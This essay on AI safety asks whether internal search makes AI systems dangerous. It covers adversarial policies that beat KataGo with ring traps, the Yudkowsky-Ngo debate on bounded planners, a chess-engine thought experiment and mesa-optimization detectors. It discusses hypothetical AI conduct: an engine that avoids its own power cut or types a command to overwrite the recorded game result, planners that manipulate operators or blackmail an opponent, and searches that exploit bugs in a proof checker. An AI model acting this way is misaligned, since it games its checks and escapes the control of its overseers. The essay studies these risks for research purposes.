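Sandmann and colleagues think similar overrides probably occur in other networks. They cite experiments on language models in which a right answer was readable in the middle layers but lost by the end, after the prompt contained false examples or when the model tended to agree with the user. They also argue that such habits could be harder to correct in models that reason in writing. Leela's search passes the value of a good position back to the move that led there, so it can find a move that the network rates low. Training for reasoning models often samples several complete answers and rewards the correct ones. If a habit leaves the right line of reasoning with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and training samples 16 answers to a problem, then about 98% of the time there is no right answer to reward, and the habit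 stays.

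## Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple tricks

A programmed search corrects nearly all of Leela's mistakes on the forgotten puzzles, but more search does not always remove a system's blind spots. The Go program KataGo has one that remains even with far more search than it needs to beat any human player.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one.

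### An opponent trained to beat one program

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a much smaller network, the adversary, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its losses. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so it searched for moves that work against KataGo in particular. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights.

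The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first trained against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring rules for computer Go. It got KataGo to pass while those rules put the adversary ahead, then passed too, which ended the game. This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search, but it stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions per move.

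Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary against it, increasing KataGo's search budget as training went on. This adversary found a weakness that search does not remove. Training it took just under 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, or about 10% by a later estimate.

### The ring of stones

The second adversary wins by capturing a group that loops and connects to itself, which the researchers call a cyclic group. It first plays a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring with an easy move but plays elsewhere until it is too late.

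*Game analysis*, a commentary on the project's website, follows one such game. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. The adversary set out the bait at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, and a player with only a few months' experience might have found a way to do it. In another game, KataGo's estimate fell from 91% to under 1%, rose above 99%, and then fell, rose and fell again within 25 moves.

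David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network evaluates a group by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the shape is the problem. They changed one or two stones to break a ring without changing who was winning or what the best move was, and many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

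The adversary is bad at Go, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's rank. When its trap fails, it can lose almost the whole board. *Cyclic attack*, a collection of its games, includes a loss to KataGo by 282.5 points on a 361-point board.

People can also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games without computer help. The opponent was a version of KataGo that the team had not set up, and it was the strongest program available on the server. Pelrine also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone.

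Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. Other people have since used the ring to beat several more programs.

### What a larger search budget buys

KataGo's 2022 network plays at a superhuman level with more than about 128 visits per move. The adversary always used 600:

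| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At 10 million visits, KataGo searches more than 16,000 times as much as its opponent and needs over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Win rates alone do not show whether search improves KataGo's judgement of rings, because a program that searches more might simply build fewer of them. Wang and colleagues therefore took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. They then let it search these positions for longer:

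| Visits | Positions where a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

More search helps here, but these games came from an earlier version of the adversary that had trained only against small search budgets. The final version trained against budgets of up to 131,072 visits and set deeper traps. In games that KataGo lost with 10 million visits, the adversary captured the ring an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in the games with 1,600 visits. Even with 1 billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost with 1 million visits per move.

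### Why the search misses the capture

KataGo's model of the game is exact, so these losses come from errors in how it evaluates positions. In most of the games it loses, the network puts KataGo's winning chances above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The search has to get almost to the end of the sequence of moves before it detects the danger.

The same network also guides where the search looks, and its value gives the search no reason to examine a threat to a ring that it rates as safe. When several moves look equally good, KataGo's selection rule divides the visits among them roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. Suppose the capture takes four moves by the opponent, and the policy gives each of them 1%. The share of visits that follow the whole line is then

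0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million, even if KataGo has only one sensible reply each time. A search of 10 million visits would probably never reach the capture, and a search of 1 billion would reach it about ten times. A real search does better than this once a few bad results come in, because it then sends more visits down the line that produced them. But until then, every line looks like a win, and the move that would save the ring looks no better than the rest.

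Leela's forgotten puzzles are much easier to correct because the search needs only one step down the right branch to reach a position that the network evaluates accurately.

### Three defenses

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to protect a Go program. Each stopped the original adversary at normal search budgets, but new adversaries got past all three.

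In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions with rings, using them to start a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%. By May 2023, the original adversary rarely won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. They also found the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing, and the adversary's dead group comes back to life. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attack won only 3% of games and the gift attack no longer worked. But another adversary, which built larger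 rings, won 75% of games against this network at 4,096 visits. Pelrine copied the large-ring attack by hand and beat the December 2023 network at the same number of visits on the third try.

Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training a defender and training an adversary for nine rounds, hoping that new attacks would run out. The final defender rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against, but the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. A person could defend against all the adversaries' rings in much the same way, but what the defender learned about one kind did not carry over well to the next. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders.

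KataGo's network combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. For the remaining defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, until it played about as well as the best humans. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. On a small board, the new network estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% in a position that Black was winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%.

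The researchers suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, since the network's design apparently does not. A program that only plays itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, so its training games may seldom include a player deliberately building a ring or punishing one.

The longer version of their paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), describes the May 2024 network as the last and strongest of its size. The researchers did not test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began to release that month. They mention another team's network that combines both designs and handles rings better but is still vulnerable.

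### Attacks that search stops and attacks that it doesn't

The attacks differ greatly in how well they hold up against a larger search budget:

| Attack | Target | Win rate at a smaller budget | Win rate at a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many capturable stones | Nine-round defender | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |
| Opening with passes | Nine-round defender | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |
| Ninth-round adversary | Nine-round defender | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
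| Second ring attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| Large ring | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |

The adversaries in the first two rows started from versions of the original adversary and trained only against the finished defender, not against the defenders from the rounds in between. One leaves many of its own stones open to capture, and the other passes on its first few moves. Giving the defender eight times as much search nearly stops both from winning. The ninth-round and large-ring adversaries still win about half their games when the defender has sixteen times as much.

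Part of the difference comes from how soon the loss follows the mistake. In the gift attack, it comes a small, fixed number of moves later, so a slightly longer search finds it, and the attack quickly becomes less effective above 1,024 visits. With a ring, the fatal mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

An adversary's low win rate at a large search budget does not prove that the defender is safe at that budget. The adversaries in the first two rows and the ninth-round adversary all practiced only against budgets of up to 512 visits, but the ninth-round adversary still does well at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues think the starting point and luck of a training run may decide which kind of attack it finds. The original adversary made little progress for a long time before it suddenly found an attack that works against deep search.

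They also compared how much extra search helps a program against an adversary with how much it helps against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. It helps less against the strongest adversaries than against the copy. So search makes these programs harder to beat, but it protects them less against someone who knows the trick than their results in ordinary games would suggest.

### How much the losses show

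These failures occurred within the game, against an opponent that had about a million practice games to look for a weakness in a program that did not change. The programs' average play is still superhuman. At 4,096 visits, the nine-round defender has an estimated rating of 5,017, over 1,100 points above the highest rating a human had reached by May 2024. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

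The programs are unreliable in the worst case. Tseng and colleagues propose a test that a program fails if a person of ordinary skill could do much better by taking over at a few well-chosen moments. Every program they tested fails, because an amateur who took over at the critical move would save the game almost every time.

These losses don't affect whether KataGo is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which does not depend on winning. They do weaken one step in the group's argument for worrying about search, which is that a search copes with new situations by working out what to do in each. KataGo searches for a move in every ring position, but its evaluation of those positions is badly wrong. Its search still aims at winning moves, so this is not the competent pursuit of a wrong goal that Hubinger and colleagues fear.

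Judged by outcomes, KataGo is an impressive optimizing system with a hole in its basin of attraction. It beats almost any opponent but reliably loses to a particular kind of weak play. Tests against ordinary opponents would not have found the hole. People had used KataGo as a playing partner since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did. Anyone who measures robustness by outcomes therefore has to specify whether the disturbances come from ordinary play or from an opponent searching for the most damaging one.

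The losses are evidence about KataGo's skill, not about what its search is about. The search can represent the ring, the stones around it and the capture. KataGo was not dangerous before the trick was discovered, and a version that never fell for it would be no more dangerous.

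## Whether more capability turns a bounded search into one that steers the world

KataGo would be a different sort of system if it could read and answer its opponent's email, even with the same search code. AI safety researchers disagree about programs whose search is confined to a game. Some think these programs are a distinct kind of system that can become arbitrarily strong without ever steering anything beyond the game. Others think they are an early stage of something that becomes dangerous as it grows more capable.

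Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the early-stage view. He argued for it in written conversations in 2021 with Richard Ngo, a researcher who thinks AI systems could do a lot of useful intellectual work before they become dangerous.

### Danger in the plan itself

Yudkowsky imagines a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips in the future. The machine has no thoughts or motives and compares no options, yet anyone who connected it to the internet would be in terrible trouble. He concludes that the danger comes from selecting outputs by their consequences, whatever the method. His view is closer to Flint's than to that of Hubinger and colleagues.

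Ngo proposed a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. It receives a description of a situation and a goal, and it writes a plan for people to read. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it, but he thought the safe version was about one line of code away from the dangerous one. If someone describes the real world to the planner and then carries out its plan, the whole system pursues the goal in reality, even though nothing inside the planner has changed.

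*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalized conversation between the forum writer Raemon and John Wentworth, explains why Wentworth doubts that having people read a plan before it is carried out is a sufficient safeguard. He imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, before anyone has chosen or carried out any of them. Most plans near the top involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything, and most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people. Human values are complicated, so plans that respect all of them are much rarer than plans that merely work.

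Suppose one plan in a million cures cancer, which takes about 20 bits of optimization to find, and one in 8,192 of those leaves people unharmed, which takes another 13. A search that stops at the first cure has done only 20 bits of selection, so its plan is almost certainly harmful. Finding a harmless cure takes all 33 bits, and the last 13 have to come from someone's description of what "harmless" means.

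One reader was unimpressed by numbers like these, because going from one good plan in a hundred to one in ten billion only means going from 7 bits to 33. This reader argued that if people can tell good plans from bad ones, they can train a search on their judgements. Another reader asked how that would work if judging one plan takes ten hours, since finding a good plan by inspection would take about 100,000 years even if one in 100 million were good. The first reader answered that people can start before a perfect plan turns up, by judging which of two bad plans is better and moving the search in that direction. Researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, by comparing its attempts.

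This is a good answer for backflips, because anyone can see which attempt came closer. It is weaker for plans whose harm is hard to see, since comparisons would favor plans that look better. Raemon also worries in the dialogue that training a system to give only reasonable-seeming plans may produce plans that hide what is wrong with them.

### Plans that are too big to write down

Another commenter thought that reviewing the plan would often be impossible, because the plan would not fit on any amount of paper. A chess program can't write out all its moves at the start of the game, since they depend on the replies. Biological research is worse, because a surprising result may require rethinking the whole subject before anyone can choose the next experiment. The commenter expected a system that only answers questions to respond to a hard request in one of four ways:

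- It finds no plan.
- It runs out of time or memory.
- It gives a plan that includes building another AI system to make decisions along the way.
- It asks for a stream of observations and suggests one small step at a time, which nobody can judge in isolation.

The first two cases are useless. In the third, people have to make the new system safe, and in the fourth, they have to trust the old one.

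Readers debated this using chess, asking whether a perfect book of advice could let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. One thought it might, if the book contained a hundred new concepts as useful as "control the center". Another was sure that Carlsen would win easily, because the beginner would still overlook captures and misapply the advice. The commenter with the four cases then accepted that some plans can be shortened a good deal without using a second reasoner, and had already allowed that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer. So the argument shows that some hard tasks need decisions made along the way, but not which tasks.

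### Ngo's ladder

Ngo replied to the dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, which requires no other change to the argument.

| Task | Does Wentworth's argument hold? |
|---|---|
| Win a chess game against a grandmaster | No |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely not |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably not |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| Cure cancer | Open |
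| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| Take over the United States | Open |
| Make advanced AI safe | Open |
| Take over the galaxy | Ngo grants this one |

Chess was once a hard problem, and the programs that solved it search through plans and pick those that work, without seizing resources. If the argument that such a search leads to seizing resources fails for chess but holds for the hardest problems, it must start to hold somewhere in between, and Ngo wanted to know what makes the difference. The fact that people need drive and long-term planning to cure cancer isn't enough to explain it. People are poor at many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why quite simple programs beat them at chess, and a system with much less drive than a person might beat them at medical research too.

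Several readers answered that a powerful enough AI would be dangerous even when asked to play chess, since it might drug its opponent or take over more computers to check its moves. Ngo agreed but thought they were answering a different question, since such a system would misbehave whatever its task was. He wanted to know what the *first* system able to do each task would be like, because people could use that system without building a more powerful one.

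Ngo compared this with human evolution. Humans took over the world before any of them had settled the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution had shaped them for living in groups rather than for number theory. An AI could have the opposite profile and be better at science than at gaining power. A sufficiently capable AI could do even the things it was worst at, so this would not last forever, but Ngo hoped it would last long enough to be useful.

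### Isolation and complete goals

One reply to the ladder was that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the world. Chess is easy for a computer and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Founding a large company is hard and closely tied to the world. Ngo thought this made sense except for where it drew the line, and asked why danger should begin at this level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

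Nobody gave a number for the level of capability at which a bounded search starts to steer the world. One reader offered an example that seemed clearly past that level, a program that makes a billion dollars through a company selling a real product against strong competitors. The program must work out how to outwit those competitors, and it then needs little more reasoning to realize that it could outwit its owners. A program that makes the money by trading shares might do so without knowing that people exist.

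A more exact answer is that a searcher is safe if people can state their goal completely for everything the searcher can model, or if they can verify what its plan will do before anyone carries it out. "Checkmate the opponent" is a complete goal for a program that can represent only chess positions. If the program can also model people, that goal leaves out nearly everything that matters. One reader imagined such a program advising its user to ask the grandmaster, before the game, about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would realize that somebody knows about an affair and would deliberately lose.

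This explains the first rung without appealing to difficulty. It also predicts that an easy task can be dangerous if the system's model is much wider than the stated goal. For example, a system told never to lose at chess can trivially succeed by never playing. A Tetris program that was supposed to avoid losing did something similar when it learned to pause the game. This did no harm because the program could only use the game's controls.

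### Four ways for a chess engine to grow

"Capability" covers several kinds of improvement. Engineers can give a chess engine more computing power, a better evaluation, a wider model or more ways to act. Each changes a different part of V(T(s, a)), the score V of the position that the model T predicts after move a from position s.

In the earlier chess example, a queen landing on h5 cuts the computer's power. Judged by the chess position alone, the queen move wins 90% of the time and the next-best move wins 70%.

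| What grows | Change to the formula | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | V looks further ahead | Plays queen to h5, with better reason |
| Evaluation | V makes better guesses | Plays queen to h5, with better reason |
| Model | T includes the wiring and the power supply | Plays the other move |
| Ways to act | The list of a gets longer | Nothing new, until the model covers the new actions |

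The capabilities in the first two rows can improve indefinitely without changing what the search is about. For example, an engine with a thousand times the computing power still has no representation of the wire.

In the third row, the objective is to win the game that is actually being played. A computer without power can't win that game, so the queen move is now worth 0 and the engine avoids it. The engine can still only move chess pieces, and nobody gave it the aim of staying switched on. Avoiding the power cut follows from its objective and its information about the wire.

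Giving the engine new actions does little by itself. If it could type commands on the computer, it would have no way to score them, because T covers only chess moves. Typing them at random might cause an accident, but the engine couldn't choose commands for their effects. If it also had the wider model, it could predict that a certain command would replace the stored position with one in which it has already won. Whether it would type that command depends on the objective. If the objective is whatever result the computer records, the command scores 100%, higher than any move on the board. It scores zero if only legal moves count toward a win.

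So the last two kinds of growth widen the scope of the search, and the first two determine how well the engine searches within that scope. But they interact. Extra computing power makes a narrow engine better at chess, and if the engine has the wide model and the command line, it also makes the engine more likely to find the command.

Yudkowsky worries mostly about that interaction. In 2021 he expected the first dangerous system to look more like MuZero than GPT-3. Operators can give MuZero a larger search by running it on more hardware, while the language model GPT-3 had no simple setting that deepened its search. A lab might build a wide system that was too weak to do harm, and the next lab might run it with a larger search.

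Chess programmers have no reason to let their engines consider actions other than chess moves, because the engines would play worse. Two moves by each side give about 1.5 million sequences. If the engine could also type any of 1,000 commands on each of its turns, there would be 1.3 billion, and the same computer could not look nearly as far ahead. Companies that sell general assistants do have a reason to broaden them, because their customers want a system that knows about the world and can use tools in it.

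### Whether narrow training stays narrow

A hand-written T will include the power supply only if someone writes it in. A trained network's model, however, contains whatever was useful in training, so anyone who holds the early-stage view needs to argue that training for one ability tends to produce others.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that drives only red cars. Nearly everything it has learned would work just as well for blue cars. One could in principle build a red-car driver that is hopeless with blue cars, but he thinks the first driver that training finds will be good at both. He makes the same point about humans. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting abilities were general enough to build nuclear power stations, which evolution had never rewarded.

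Ngo pointed out two differences between human evolution and training a network. Genes carry so little information that each human has to learn about the world from scratch, which favored general learning, but a network has no such bottleneck. Our ancestors also had to survive all day in a dangerous environment, while developers can train a network on questions and answers. He expected such a network to lack abilities nobody had trained, such as a long memory or staying on a project for a month. Yudkowsky accepted the point about genes but answered the one about memory by citing a language model that, as he recalled, had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and still worked on passages of about 4,000. So a limit that training leaves by accident may not be where people expect.

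They also disagreed about how narrowly a planner would have to focus on its problem. Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought 1% was lethal in a system clever enough to design microscopic machines. He thought the share would have to be so small that the system never finished working out how to get rid of its operators.

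The two sides mostly agree about a system trained only on chess. Its inputs and outputs give training nothing to reward except good moves, so it has no way to learn about the world. They disagree about a model that already has that knowledge. One commenter imagined training a model on everything people have written and then pushing it extremely hard never to lose at chess, and expected it to find ways of winning outside the game. The reply was that this would just produce a general model that is also very good at chess, unless the training deliberately rewarded things like threatening opponents. The outcome probably depends on whether the model could ever win by other means during training and whether those wins counted.

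### A rung that somebody has now climbed

When Ngo drew up the ladder, computers had reached only the first rung for certain. They reached the third on November 20, 2026, with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude, the AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

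Yudkowsky had granted in 2021 that mathematics might be a special case. A shallow system with a vast memory and a deep search might prove a famous conjecture without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He thought useful science would be more dangerous than theorem-proving, partly because people have to judge the results, whereas a machine can check a proof. The system would also have to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments, which means choosing actions by what they will cause. Forming those hypotheses takes a wider model than the chess engine has, and running experiments gives the system more ways to act.

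However, the system that proved the Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit the description of a shallow theorem-prover. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes it as an unreleased Anthropic model that Alpöge prompted patiently. Anthropic has used a general-purpose research model for similar work: a team of agents running on it translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in just under two weeks. An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis failed but produced a new result. Anthropic reports that Claude then volunteered to write up the result as a paper, which a chess engine couldn't do, and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

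The model also did not work alone, and a mathematician did some of the steering. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, a newsletter on AI in science, cites reporting that Alpöge worked repeatedly with Claude over months, whereas most of a large batch of OpenAI results from October took a single prompt. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it, unlike other recent proofs by AI.

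Ngo's guess about this rung has held up. Williams recalls a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which an AI agent, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, converts the solar system into computing hardware. The real system wrote a very long proof. Readers had argued that this rung would be safe because the task is isolated from the world. That explanation has not really been tested, because the system that did the isolated task was a general model, which can also write software and discuss people.

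Even this task was not completely isolated from the world. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said any such proof must face: whether the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, whether the code runs, whether it proves what it states, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean's core. The last question matters because a search for something the checker accepts could succeed without finding a proof, by exploiting a fault in the software, which is not a mathematical object. Running several checkers closed that gap, so people could accept a result that would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary prose, but no checker of this kind exists for a plan to cure cancer.

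### Two readings of the proof

Yudkowsky took the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as a serious warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him saying the methods should generalize to "anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the stockpile is not a bomb, but the process that made it may be able to enrich it further.

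Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that progress will now be fast but is more optimistic about safety. Superhuman research arrived before AI systems could act with broad independence in the real world. Snider considers this order lucky because the labs were training for both and nobody planned which would come first. Ngo had hoped for the same order. Williams adds that the skill may not carry far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

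The harmless proof favors Ngo only slightly, because the early-stage view did not require disaster at this rung. Suppose someone starts out undecided and thinks a harmless proof was 95% likely if bounded searchers are a separate kind, and 70% likely if they are an early stage. The proof should move that person from 50% to about 58% in favor of a separate kind. It is stronger evidence about which systems get built. Anyone who expected a specialized theorem-prover with no knowledge of the world to reach the third rung should now expect general models to reach the higher rungs too, where narrow scope will not be a reason for reassurance.

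The comparison with uranium may be misleading in one respect, because enrichment is a single scale and more of it always brings a bomb closer. Stronger proof search could be growth of the first two kinds, which doesn't widen the search's scope. But these models already have a broad model of the world, so the better search may not stay limited to mathematics. Yudkowsky's point about AI research is the strongest part of his case because a program that trains another program can be tested automatically, much like a proof, and can also add to what the next system knows and does.

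Growth of the first two kinds doesn't guarantee reliability either, as KataGo's losses to rings show. A general system could also become much better at research and keep some absurd weakness, so its failures on odd tasks would be weak evidence that it is still harmless.

### What would settle it

Yudkowsky agrees that a powerful but narrow searcher is possible in principle, and Ngo agrees that a sufficiently general and powerful one is dangerous. They still disagree about what the first system to reach each level of capability will be like, but this is an empirical question, so evidence could narrow the disagreement.

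Researchers could test the kinds of capability growth separately by giving a model a bounded task, such as winning a chess game, in a sealed environment where it could also win by interfering with the software. They would raise only its search budget, then only its knowledge and tools. If interference became more common with search alone, even under instructions that clearly ruled it out, that would support the early-stage view. If interference depended almost entirely on the tools and on how completely the instructions stated the goal, that would strengthen the case for judging a search by its scope. The experiment would need repeating on stronger models, since a weak one may never find the opportunity to interfere.

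Another test would measure how much narrow training helps with other skills. Researchers would train a network only on mathematics until it was better than any person, then measure how much further training it needed before it could negotiate or run a business. If it learned these much faster than a fresh network does, the comparison to red cars and blue cars would be right. Claude can't be used for this test because it had read about both business and mathematics from the start. A purely mathematical network would also be hard to make. One reader of the 2021 debate noted that theorems drawn at random contain no information about the physical world but are mostly useless, while the theorems that interest mathematicians contain some information about the people who chose them.

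Ngo suggested asking how much a system that designs tiny machines would gain in training from learning about people, compared with learning more engineering. If it would gain almost nothing, training would do little to make it good at manipulation. Yudkowsky objected that humans developed nuclear power even though their ancestors gained nothing from it. He said he would change his mind about the task itself if designing such machines posed only the kinds of difficulty that protein folding does. People might then be able to do it with a successor to AlphaFold 2, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the successor would be just as safe as AlphaFold 2.

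The way AI systems complete the tasks on the middle rungs of the ladder will partly answer the question, without a dedicated experiment. If the first effective AI-designed cancer treatments come from programs that predict molecules while people run the laboratories, then Wentworth's argument begins to hold somewhere above that rung. If they come from agents that spend months choosing experiments, hiring contractors and managing a budget, then that rung required a wide model and many ways to act, and how those agents treated the people around them will be much better evidence than a proof in Lean.

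## What an audit learns from finding search inside a network

If auditors had a tool that could detect internal search in a network, they would still have to decide whether to treat a detection as an alarm. That depends partly on how many dangerous networks the tool flags, and even more on how many harmless ones it flags too.

### Nine dangerous networks among 207 alarms

In an invented example, 10 out of 1,000 networks robustly steer the world toward outcomes that nobody wants. A detector flags 9 of these 10, along with 20% of the 990 harmless networks.

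| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| Total | 207 | 793 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 207 alarms are true, or about 4%. The detector catches 90% of the dangerous networks, but there are 99 harmless networks for every dangerous one, so the false alarms swamp the true ones. In general,

share of alarms that are true = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

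Here p is the share of all networks that are dangerous, h is the share of dangerous networks that the detector flags, and f is the share of harmless networks that it flags. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 198 | 4% |
| The detector catches all 10 dangerous networks | 10 | 198 | 5% |
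| It flags 5% of harmless networks | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| It flags 1% of harmless networks | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 100 of the 1,000 networks are dangerous | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| It flags 95% of harmless networks | 9 | 941 | 0.9% |

Cutting the false alarms improves the result a great deal, but catching the tenth dangerous network hardly changes it. In the last row, a network that sets off an alarm is slightly less likely to be dangerous than one picked at random, which has a 1% chance.

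An auditor who treats search as evidence of danger, rather than proof, needs to know h / f, the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of danger. In the original example it is 4.5, so an alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:22. In practice, f would depend on how often harmless networks search and on what the detector counts as a search.

### A network that fits a line to its input

One clear false alarm would come from networks that their discoverers call mesa-optimizers. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in artificial sequences. Each sequence followed its own randomly chosen rule, so a network had to work out the rule from the items it had already received.

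The items were lists of numbers, but single numbers are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the sequence so far is 8, 4, 2, and each item is the previous one multiplied by an unknown number Φ. The squared error of a guess at Φ on the items so far is

L(Φ) = ½(4 − 8Φ)² + ½(2 − 4Φ)²

This is the objective, and fitting Φ to it is linear regression. The slope of L is −40 at a first guess of 0. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 moves the guess to 0.4, which predicts 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the next item. Further steps would move the guess to 0.48, then 0.496, and eventually to 0.5, which predicts the right answer, 1.

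A network can get the same 0.8 without computing a slope. For each earlier item, it multiplies that item by the current one and by the item that came next, then adds up the results:

0.01 × (8 × 2 × 4 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 0.8

Attention heads compute sums of this kind. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single simplified attention layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on the error. They then found that training produces such a layer. Its weights had the predicted pattern, and its error settled at the level one gradient step achieves with the best step size and starting guess.

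In deeper networks, the early layers bind neighboring items into pairs, which serve as the examples for the regression. Later layers improve the prediction and rescale the data so that each step makes more progress. As sequences got longer, the error of an ordinary seven-layer transformer fell almost exactly as it did for a seven-step method that the researchers had worked out on paper. They had tuned that method for accuracy, not to imitate the network.

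Although trained only to continue sequences, the networks could also solve regression problems that came as questions with answers. They did this less well than the best method, partly because they also paired each answer with the next question, as if the answer led to it.

Training does not always produce this algorithm. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to take one gradient step if the data meet a certain condition, but that it generally learns something else.

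A detector of gradient descent would flag these networks, but one that looks for several candidates and a score for each might not, because a single step never compares two alternatives. The networks are harmless in either case. Their candidates are values of Φ, their objective concerns numbers already in the sequence, and their result is a prediction. Nothing in the calculation represents what happens after somebody reads that prediction. The paper calls the networks "mesa-optimizers" because the algorithm came from training, and it describes them as a toy model.

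Researchers do not know how far large language models learn in this way from the examples in a prompt. If most do, a detector that counts regression as search would flag nearly every language model, as in the last row of the table. Even when a flagged model was dangerous, the detector would be right only by accident, because the danger would come from some other part of the model's computation.

### Layers that people built to optimize

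Engineers sometimes put a search into a network on purpose. Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built a layer whose output is the solution of an optimization problem:

output = the z that minimizes ½zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

Here z is a list of numbers. The top line scores each possible list, and the constraints rule some lists out. Training or the preceding layer sets the other quantities, so the network learns which problem to solve. The layer solves it by improving a candidate step by step until it meets the conditions for the best solution.

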